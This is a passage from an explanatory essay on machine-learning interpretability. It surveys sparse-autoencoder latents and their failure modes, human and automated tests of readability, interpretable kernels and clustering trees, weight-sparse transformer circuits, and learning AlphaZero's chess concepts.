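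### Split features, absorbed features and different runs

A sparse dictionary can also divide up what the network represents in a way that lowers the training loss. Suppose a layer represents poodles as (1, 0.3) and terriers as (1, −0.3), where the first coordinate means "dog". One latent along (1, 0) covers both breeds but leaves a squared error of 0.09 on each picture. Using a separate latent for each breed removes the error and still activates only one latent per picture. A dictionary with room for both will therefore tend to split "dog" by breed. Both latents are easy to name, but the dictionary no longer has one for "dog" in general. Shi and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder can still score well when it splits one feature of the network into several latents.

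Absorption, a related problem, occurs when a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers, as in the earlier dictionary with one entry for poodles and another for all other dogs. Chanin and colleagues studied both problems in 2025, and their work led Korznikov and colleagues to include absorption in their list of known failures.

The automated score rarely detects absorption. Suppose 1% of texts mention a dog, 5% of those mention a poodle, and a latent is active on all the dog texts except the poodle ones. Its description will be "mentions of dogs", which is wrong for 0.05% of all texts. If each test samples 50 random texts on which the latent is inactive, only about one test in 40 will include a poodle text, so the description will usually get a nearly perfect score. But anyone who trusts the description and takes an inactive latent to mean that a text doesn't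 mention a dog will be wrong about every poodle text.

Repeating the training can also produce a different dictionary, even when the network and the data stay the same and only the dictionary's random start changes. McCann's dictionaries, by contrast, failed on networks trained from other seeds. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title states the finding, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a 2026 workshop paper by Gerasimov and colleagues, *Unstable features, reproducible subspaces*. The workshop paper's title suggests something similar to principal components with tied variances, where the space is stable but the axes within it are not.

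The usual scores don't settle which dictionary to prefer. Two frozen decoders with different seeds have essentially unrelated directions, yet there is little reason to expect one to score much better than the other on sparse probing. A stricter test is whether the same latents reappear in a second run, and a frozen decoder can't pass it. Disagreement between runs makes it hard to claim that either set of latents is the network's own, but the latents in both can still be readable, just as "language" and "general ability" were both good names for exam factors.

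### What people can do with a latent

All the scores so far rely on a language model as the reader, but several studies of image networks have tested people. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest direct comparison of units with dictionary entries, in which 481 participants gave 16,835 responses about two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or a dictionary entry and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group.

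People did better with dictionary entries than with units in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 was the more interpretable network only when the researchers compared dictionary entries. Their measurements suggest that it spreads its features over more units, which would make judging it by single units misleading.

However, the dictionaries came from non-negative matrix factorization, not sparse autoencoders. The factorization approximates a table of activations as a product of two tables without negative entries. For each of the 80 units per network, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from them and tested the direction that was most often the strongest. This selection gives the direction an advantage over a latent picked at random from a dictionary of thousands.

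Choosing between two images can also be too easy. In a later study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which should carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. They apparently could succeed by working out what the unit did not respond to.

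The 2026 study therefore used harder tasks. It used sparse autoencoders with 3,840 or 7,680 latents for each of six vision transformers. Participants saw nine images that activated a latent, heatmaps of where it was active, and an artificial image designed to activate it. They then either clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new image or described the latent in their own words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

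On the clicking task, clicking a place with average activity scores 50 and clicking the most active place scores 100. The median score was 86 for an ordinary supervised transformer and 71 for DINOv2, a more recent model trained without labels. People could predict the latents' activity to some extent in every network, and quite well in some. The selection of latents also favored higher scores, because the researchers chose those that mattered most to a classifier and excluded those active on more than 10% of image patches.

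Colin and colleagues warn that a model can feel more interpretable than it is. DINOv2's latents got the highest average confidence rating of the six, 3.68 out of 5, but the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between people's descriptions.

In a September 2026 study, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the automated score to images. They cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had one model caption each piece. Another model, Gemma, described a latent from the captions and then predicted its activity on other pieces, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. Across 27 combinations of dictionary design, image network and dataset, reconstruction was good, with R² of at least 0.89, but the mean interpretability score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 19% of the variation in activity. The captions were often generic, so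 the low scores may be partly due to the test rather than the latents.

They checked the automated score against 16 people on just two latents. Most participants correctly recognized "branches" and "water". When they predicted the activity in each piece of an image, their average correlations were 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for Gemma. Finding the name was therefore easier than using it to predict values. Across 14 images, people's and Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so it is hard to say how well the automated score can stand in for people. Other common measures, including one designed to detect whether a latent has a single meaning, did not correlate strongly with the automated score.

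### No name, or a name with no use

A latent can be explicit and still have no adequate description. Heap and colleagues give an example from layer 12 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. The latent was active on "in JDK" in a sentence about the programming language Java, on some unprintable characters after "three-dimensional space", and on pieces of a computer file path. The language model's description, which would fit almost any text, was of various punctuation and grammatical elements that separate words or phrases, including commas, prepositions and determiners.

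How many latents lack a good description depends on the test. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a pilot in which GPT-5.4 rated how clear the common concept was in images generated to activate each of 100 random latents and 100 random units of an image model. No person rated the images. The success rate was 74% for the latents and 28% for the units, so about a quarter of the latents failed even though the test only required recognizing a theme, which is easier than predicting activity. The low correlations that Chiaburu and colleagues found suggest that a stricter test would leave many more latents without a good description.

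A different failure occurs when the network doesn't use a latent that has an accurate name. The "small" latent in the randomized Pythia is a clear case, because that network predicts so poorly that it has no skill for the latent to contribute to. The failure is harder to notice in a trained network, because the name is based on the inputs that activate the latent, so it describes only what the encoder responds to. The latent's effect on the output depends on its decoder direction and on the later layers. Shi and colleagues therefore treat an accurate description and an effect on the output as evidence for different claims.

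These failures can occur independently. The unnamed latent in Pythia may strongly affect the model's predictions, and a better describer or more varied examples might still yield a name for it. For a named latent, more examples can't show whether the network uses it. That requires changing the latent's value and measuring the effect on the output.

### What the defence rescues

Supporters of sparse dictionaries can accept these results and still make a good case for the method. Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues also don't claim that dictionaries for trained networks find nothing beyond what random networks contain.

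There is good evidence that sparse coordinates are often easier to name than the original ones. Besides the image studies, Klindt and colleagues cite a 2015 study of word vectors by Faruqui and colleagues, in which people had to spot the word that didn't belong. With sparse coordinates, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 57% for the original ones, and agreed with each other more often.

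The improvement in interpretability over single units may come largely from no longer reading one unit at a time, rather than from sparse autoencoders in particular. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) used an image model to score directions by the similarity of their five most activating images. In an early layer of a ResNet50, directions from K-means, which groups similar activations into clusters, scored higher on average than single units and directions from a sparse autoencoder. The score matched human judgments only moderately well, and only in early layers.

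Comparisons with better baselines can also favour dictionaries. Heap and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues in which dictionaries extracted considerably more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, does not correspond to a single input token, so a random network can't score well on it just by preserving information about individual tokens. Korznikov and colleagues propose using their frozen dictionaries as baselines too, because a new design that clearly beat them would provide better evidence that it had learned something.

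A latent can also be useful without being part of a correct list of the network's features. Shi and colleagues conclude that recovered features support detection and intervention in particular settings. Someone who uses one latent to flag French texts needs to know how often it is right on labelled texts similar to those they want to flag. Someone who uses it to steer a model needs to measure what changes when they raise or lower its value, including unintended effects. Neither use requires names for the other 73,727 latents, or a second training run that produces the same dictionary. Both uses can still fail, and Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks.

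Because the feature map is explicit, anyone who has the encoder can compute a latent on new inputs and check whether its proposed name is wrong.

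## Explicit maps that people can read, and what makes them readable

With a sparse dictionary, researchers learn the features first and look for names afterwards. They can instead restrict the map in advance so that its features can be named in terms of the inputs. The quadratic kernel on window sizes happens to have such features, because each of its three features is a product of two lengths. Other methods are designed to produce them, which involves a tradeoff.

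### Kernels that add up over the variables

An additive kernel compares two inputs one variable at a time and adds the results:

K(x, y) = K₁(x₁, y₁) + K₂(x₂, y₂) + … + K_d(x_d, y_d).

When a kernel is a sum of kernels that each use a single variable, listing the features of every term gives a feature map for the whole kernel. Each feature then depends on only one variable, which is impossible for the Gaussian kernel on many datasets.

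Such kernels are common in computer vision, where they are used to compare histograms. Fleissner and colleagues derive the features of three of them. Hellinger's kernel adds up √(xᵢyᵢ), so its features are √x₁, √x₂ and so on. If x₁ is the share of red pixels in a photograph, the first feature of a photograph that is 25% red is √0.25 = 0.5.

The histogram intersection kernel sums the smaller of xᵢ and yᵢ over all variables. Suppose x₁ takes only the values 1, 3 and 4 in the data. The kernel then has three features for x₁. The first is 1 for every input, the second is √2 if x₁ is at least 3 and 0 otherwise, and the third is 1 if x₁ is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. An input with x₁ = 3 has the features (1, √2, 0), an input with x₁ = 4 has (1, √2, 1), and their inner product is 3, the smaller value. This map can be very long because it has one feature for each distinct value of each variable. But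 a model's weighted features for x₁ add up to a step function, which a reader can plot as a single graph of how the prediction changes as x₁ rises, so 100 graphs are enough to show a model with 100 variables and 50,000 features.

An additive model can't represent interactions. Widening a window from 1 metre to 2 adds 1 square metre of glass if the window is 1 metre high and 3 square metres if it is 3 metres high. In an additive model, that widening has the same effect at every height, so no such model can compute the area.

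### Reading clusters off a tree

Fleissner and colleagues wanted to keep the Gaussian kernel's flexibility for clustering. K-means divides data into k clusters to minimise the sum of squared distances between the points and the centres of their clusters. Kernel k-means measures these distances in the kernel's feature space, so it can find clusters with curved boundaries that ordinary k-means misses.

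The Gaussian kernel is a product of one-variable kernels, exp(−γ(x₁ − y₁)²) · exp(−γ(x₂ − y₂)²) and so on. Fleissner and colleagues replace the product with a sum, which gives an additive kernel whose features are damped powers of single variables. They keep only the powers up to the fifth. They call these surrogate features because they correspond to a different measure of similarity. With two variables, points that agree on one and are far apart on the other have a Gaussian similarity close to 0, but a surrogate similarity close to 1 out of a possible 2.

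The method has four steps:

1. Cluster the data by kernel k-means with the true Gaussian kernel.
2. Compute the surrogate features of every point and the centre of each cluster in those features.
3. Build a decision tree in which each branch compares one surrogate feature with a threshold. Choose the threshold that separates some of the centres while cutting off as few points as possible from their own centre, and stop when every leaf contains one centre.
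4. Translate each threshold into a range of one original variable.

For example, with γ = 1/2 the feature x·exp(−x²/2) rises to 0.607 at x = 1 and then falls, so testing whether the feature is at least 0.5 is the same as testing whether x is between about 0.60 and 1.47. This works for positive inputs, and one can always shift the data to make them positive because the Gaussian kernel depends only on differences between inputs.

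The tree's clusters differ from the original ones, but Fleissner and colleagues prove that, with enough powers, their cost is at most a constant times dk² times the lowest possible cost. The factor d comes from the switch to surrogate features. Let sᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1, be the similarity of two points on variable i. Their squared distance is 2(1 − s₁s₂⋯s_d) in the Gaussian feature space and 2[(1 − s₁) + … + (1 − s_d)] in the surrogate space. The second distance is never smaller than the first, and it is at most d times the first because no sᵢ is smaller than the product of them all. The same inequalities hold for the costs, which are built from squared distances between points in the same cluster. The factor k² comes from the tree, because the mistakes at one level can multiply the cost by about k and there can be up to k levels.

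This guarantee is loose. One of the test datasets describes 569 benign and malignant breast cells by 30 measurements, so with two clusters dk² is 120, before multiplying by the constant. In practice, the tree imitated the kernel clusters well and agreed with the diagnoses slightly better than the kernel clusters did. A tree for two clusters has two leaves, so the whole model is a single test of one measurement.

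Fleissner and colleagues point out that the ratio of costs can also be close to 1 when the tree's clusters look quite different from the originals. Gaussian feature vectors have length 1, so the total cost can't exceed the number of points. If the best clustering costs half that, even a very bad tree costs at most twice as much.

For the quadratic kernel, no finite bound exists, as four points show: (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The kernel gives the first two points identical features, and likewise the last two, so these two clusters have zero cost. No single question about one variable can separate them, so a tree that asks only one such question has a positive cost, which exceeds any finite multiple of zero. Yet a person can easily describe the clusters by whether the two coordinates have the same sign. A small tree of one-variable questions is one readable format among several,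 and it can miss a distinction that takes only a few words to state.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask more generally when a shallow tree can replace a complicated classifier. They fix the set of simple questions from which the trees are built and prove that one of three things must be true: the trees can't get arbitrarily close to the classifier; they can, but the required accuracy alone doesn't limit the depth needed; or one fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and every data distribution.

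Whether a decision tree can reproduce a classifier that picks out the points inside a circle depends on the questions the tree can use. Questions about vertical position alone fail, because they can't distinguish points at the same height. Questions about which side of a line a point is on succeed, but the tree may have to grow as data points get closer to the edge of the circle. If no data fall in a thin ring around the circle, a polygon can be drawn within the ring, so a fixed number of lines is enough. In the theory, a question's simplicity depends on how flexible the whole set of questions is. "Is this weighted sum of 784 pixels positive?" can therefore count as simple, so a shallow tree may still use questions that nobody can follow.

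### Weights on the original variables

A linear model with one weight per named variable is the most familiar readable format. In *Interpretable Kernels*, Groenen and Greenacre (2025) show how to rewrite a kernel model's predictions in this form. The rewritten model reproduces the training predictions exactly when there are at least as many variables as training examples and no example's data is a linear combination of the others'.

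A small example shows why the match is exact. Suppose the two training examples are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and a kernel model predicts 5 for the first and 7 for the second. The weights (5, 7, 0) give these predictions, and so do (0, 2, 5) and (1, 3, 4). Groenen and Greenacre's formula selects the last set, which has the smallest sum of squares. Such weights would exist for any two predictions, even random ones, so the match doesn't show that the kernel model is linear in the variables.

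The three sets of weights also give different predictions for new inputs. For (1, 1, 1) they predict 12, 7 and 8, and the kernel model may give a fourth value. Groenen and Greenacre acknowledge that the exact match doesn't extend to test data. They predicted the sugar content of apples from 255 variables derived from the light spectrum, training on 119 apples at a time. The kernel model and its linear version had identical training errors, but on new apples the kernel model did better in about 62 of 100 random splits.

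When there are fewer variables than examples, the linear version is approximate even on the training data. The second dataset contains the proportions of 48 genera of gut bacteria in 975 people, 662 of whom have Crohn's disease. The table gives the median share of wrong diagnoses over 100 splits.

| Method | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel model | 2.9% | 16.3% |
| Its linear version | 17.3% | 20.0% |
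| Ordinary logistic regression | 16.9% | 20.6% |

The readable version behaves much more like ordinary logistic regression than like the kernel model it came from, and it has lost most of the kernel's advantage. Its weights are still informative, since they consistently link *Dialister* with the disease and *Roseburia* with its absence.

Probably no one could read thousands of such weights. The 255 apple weights are manageable because wavelengths have a natural order, so a reader can plot the weights as a curve and look for peaks. A study with 20,000 genes and 100 patients would satisfy the condition for an exact match, but genes have no comparable order. Sorting the weights by size doesn't help enough, because if ten variables are copies of one another, the formula gives each a tenth of the group's total weight, and a list of the largest weights could leave out the most important group.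 For the bacteria, a shorter list reduces accuracy only slightly. An earlier analysis by Greenacre kept 14 of the 48 genera and misclassified 21.4% of the test cases, although on only one split.

Another approach is to start with a small map instead of translating a large one. *Low-dimensional Interpretable Kernels with Conic Discriminant Functions for Classification* (Ceylan and Birbil, 2020) keeps the original variables and adds a single feature, the distance from a chosen anchor point. The anchor can be the average of the data, so in medical data the new feature might measure how unusual a patient is. On the Wilt dataset, the extra feature raised accuracy from 70.6% to 83.6%, compared with 81.8% for the Gaussian kernel. On the Phoneme dataset it didn't help, and even with one distance feature per variable, accuracy reached only 76.8%, compared with 87.6% for the Gaussian kernel. Whether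 a short, readable map is good enough depends on the data and has to be tested.

### Two features against eight

These methods rest on the assumption that people understand a model better when they can see a few named features. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people in total (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

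Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms. The researchers varied whether the model used two of these facts or all eight, and whether participants could see the model's weights. On ordinary apartments, both models gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

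In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights guessed worst, behind even people who saw no weights. The second experiment had the same result, but both times the researchers noticed it only in an analysis they hadn't planned. All eight features had plain names, and anyone with a calculator could have computed the prediction exactly. For people making quick estimates, seeing eight weights was apparently less useful than watching the model's predictions.

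Seeing a simple model didn't lead people to follow it more closely, though doing so would have made them more accurate. Seeing the weights also made it harder for people to correct some of the model's mistakes. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model predicted far too high a price because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't.

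The effect depended on the procedure. It reappeared in the second experiment, which used lower prices, but not in the third, where people gave their own estimates before they heard of the model. It returned in the fourth, but disappeared when a message pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the effect to information overload. Yet the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two weights are not much information. Perhaps the weights drew people's attention away from the apartment.

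The participants were laypeople working on one kind of task, and experts might do better. Seeing the model's weights hindered participants who were trying to price an apartment, but it helped the researchers look for the model's failures. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price.

### Networks with few connections

A language model has far more than eight parts, but a reader may need only a few of them to follow one behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix, and they gradually reduced the number kept until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

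This limit also restricts rotations of the residual stream, which are unrestricted in an ordinary transformer. After a 45° rotation, a layer that read one coordinate with the weights (1, 0) needs the weights (0.71, −0.71), so it uses two connections instead of one. Most rotated copies of a sparse model would therefore exceed the limit.

To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of dense models that predicted code equally well.

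One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

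A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long nested list would dilute the average and make the model use too few closing brackets, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it use too many. Both predictions were correct, and dilution also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because people used the description to predict behaviour they had not yet seen.

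Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models with readable circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models can have both smaller circuits and better predictions, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still hard, and the researchers think such sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

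Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and picked them because they looked simple. Their main score counts connections and doesn't test whether anyone understands the circuits. Some nodes still take part in several unrelated tasks. Freezing the rest of the model shows that a circuit is sufficient, and removing the circuit badly damages performance, but the intact model could still work somewhat differently from the description. Gao and colleagues accept that a stricter test is necessary. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), extends the claim to single weights and cites a critique titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

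For existing models, the researchers trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with learned maps to translate activations between them. Changing the "quote type" signal in the sparse network and translating that change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. They report one other example, with a weaker effect.

### Features without a word

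People had names for bathrooms, bacteria and quotation marks before anyone built a model, but a network that plays chess better than any person may use distinctions that have no name. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such distinctions in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activations. To find each direction, they searched for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values that met conditions drawn from AlphaZero's play, including the moves it considers when looking ahead. They then kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that it helped another program that didn't have it, and if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

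The researchers chose positions that illustrated the concepts and gave them to four top grandmasters as puzzles, without naming the concepts. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters chose the same moves as AlphaZero more often than before.

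The study is small, and practice may account for part of the improvement. Finding AlphaZero's move is also different from predicting the value of a direction in its network, since a player might find the move for another reason. Many of the concepts combined familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways, which probably made them easier for grandmasters to learn but would not have helped a beginner. Still, the result shows that people can learn something from a network's features even when nobody has a word for them. Well-chosen examples can replace a short description if the reader can generalize from them to new cases.

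Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts, so people need to coin new words, both to teach machines their own concepts and to learn the machines' concepts. A useful word has to be general enough to apply in many contexts and specific enough to carry precise information. They demonstrate this with one new word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. In both cases, people use the word to control the model. It is harder to show that people can learn a word for a concept that only the machine has.

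A new word for a feature helps only once people have learned when to apply it. Calling a pattern of television static "glim" wouldn't help anyone judge how much of it a new image contains. To test whether people can learn a feature, one could show them images labeled with its correct values, ask them to predict the values for new images, and count how many examples they need. A feature they learn from ten examples is nearly as good as one that already has a name, but if they still can't predict it after ten thousand, it is unreadable to them.

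Whether a latent can be named therefore depends on who is reading and when. When a language model fails to describe a latent, a specialist might still recognize it at once or learn it from a page of examples. But training readers has limits. Grandmasters needed years of study before they could learn a few new concepts from AlphaZero, and nobody has time to learn a new concept for each of 73,728 latents.
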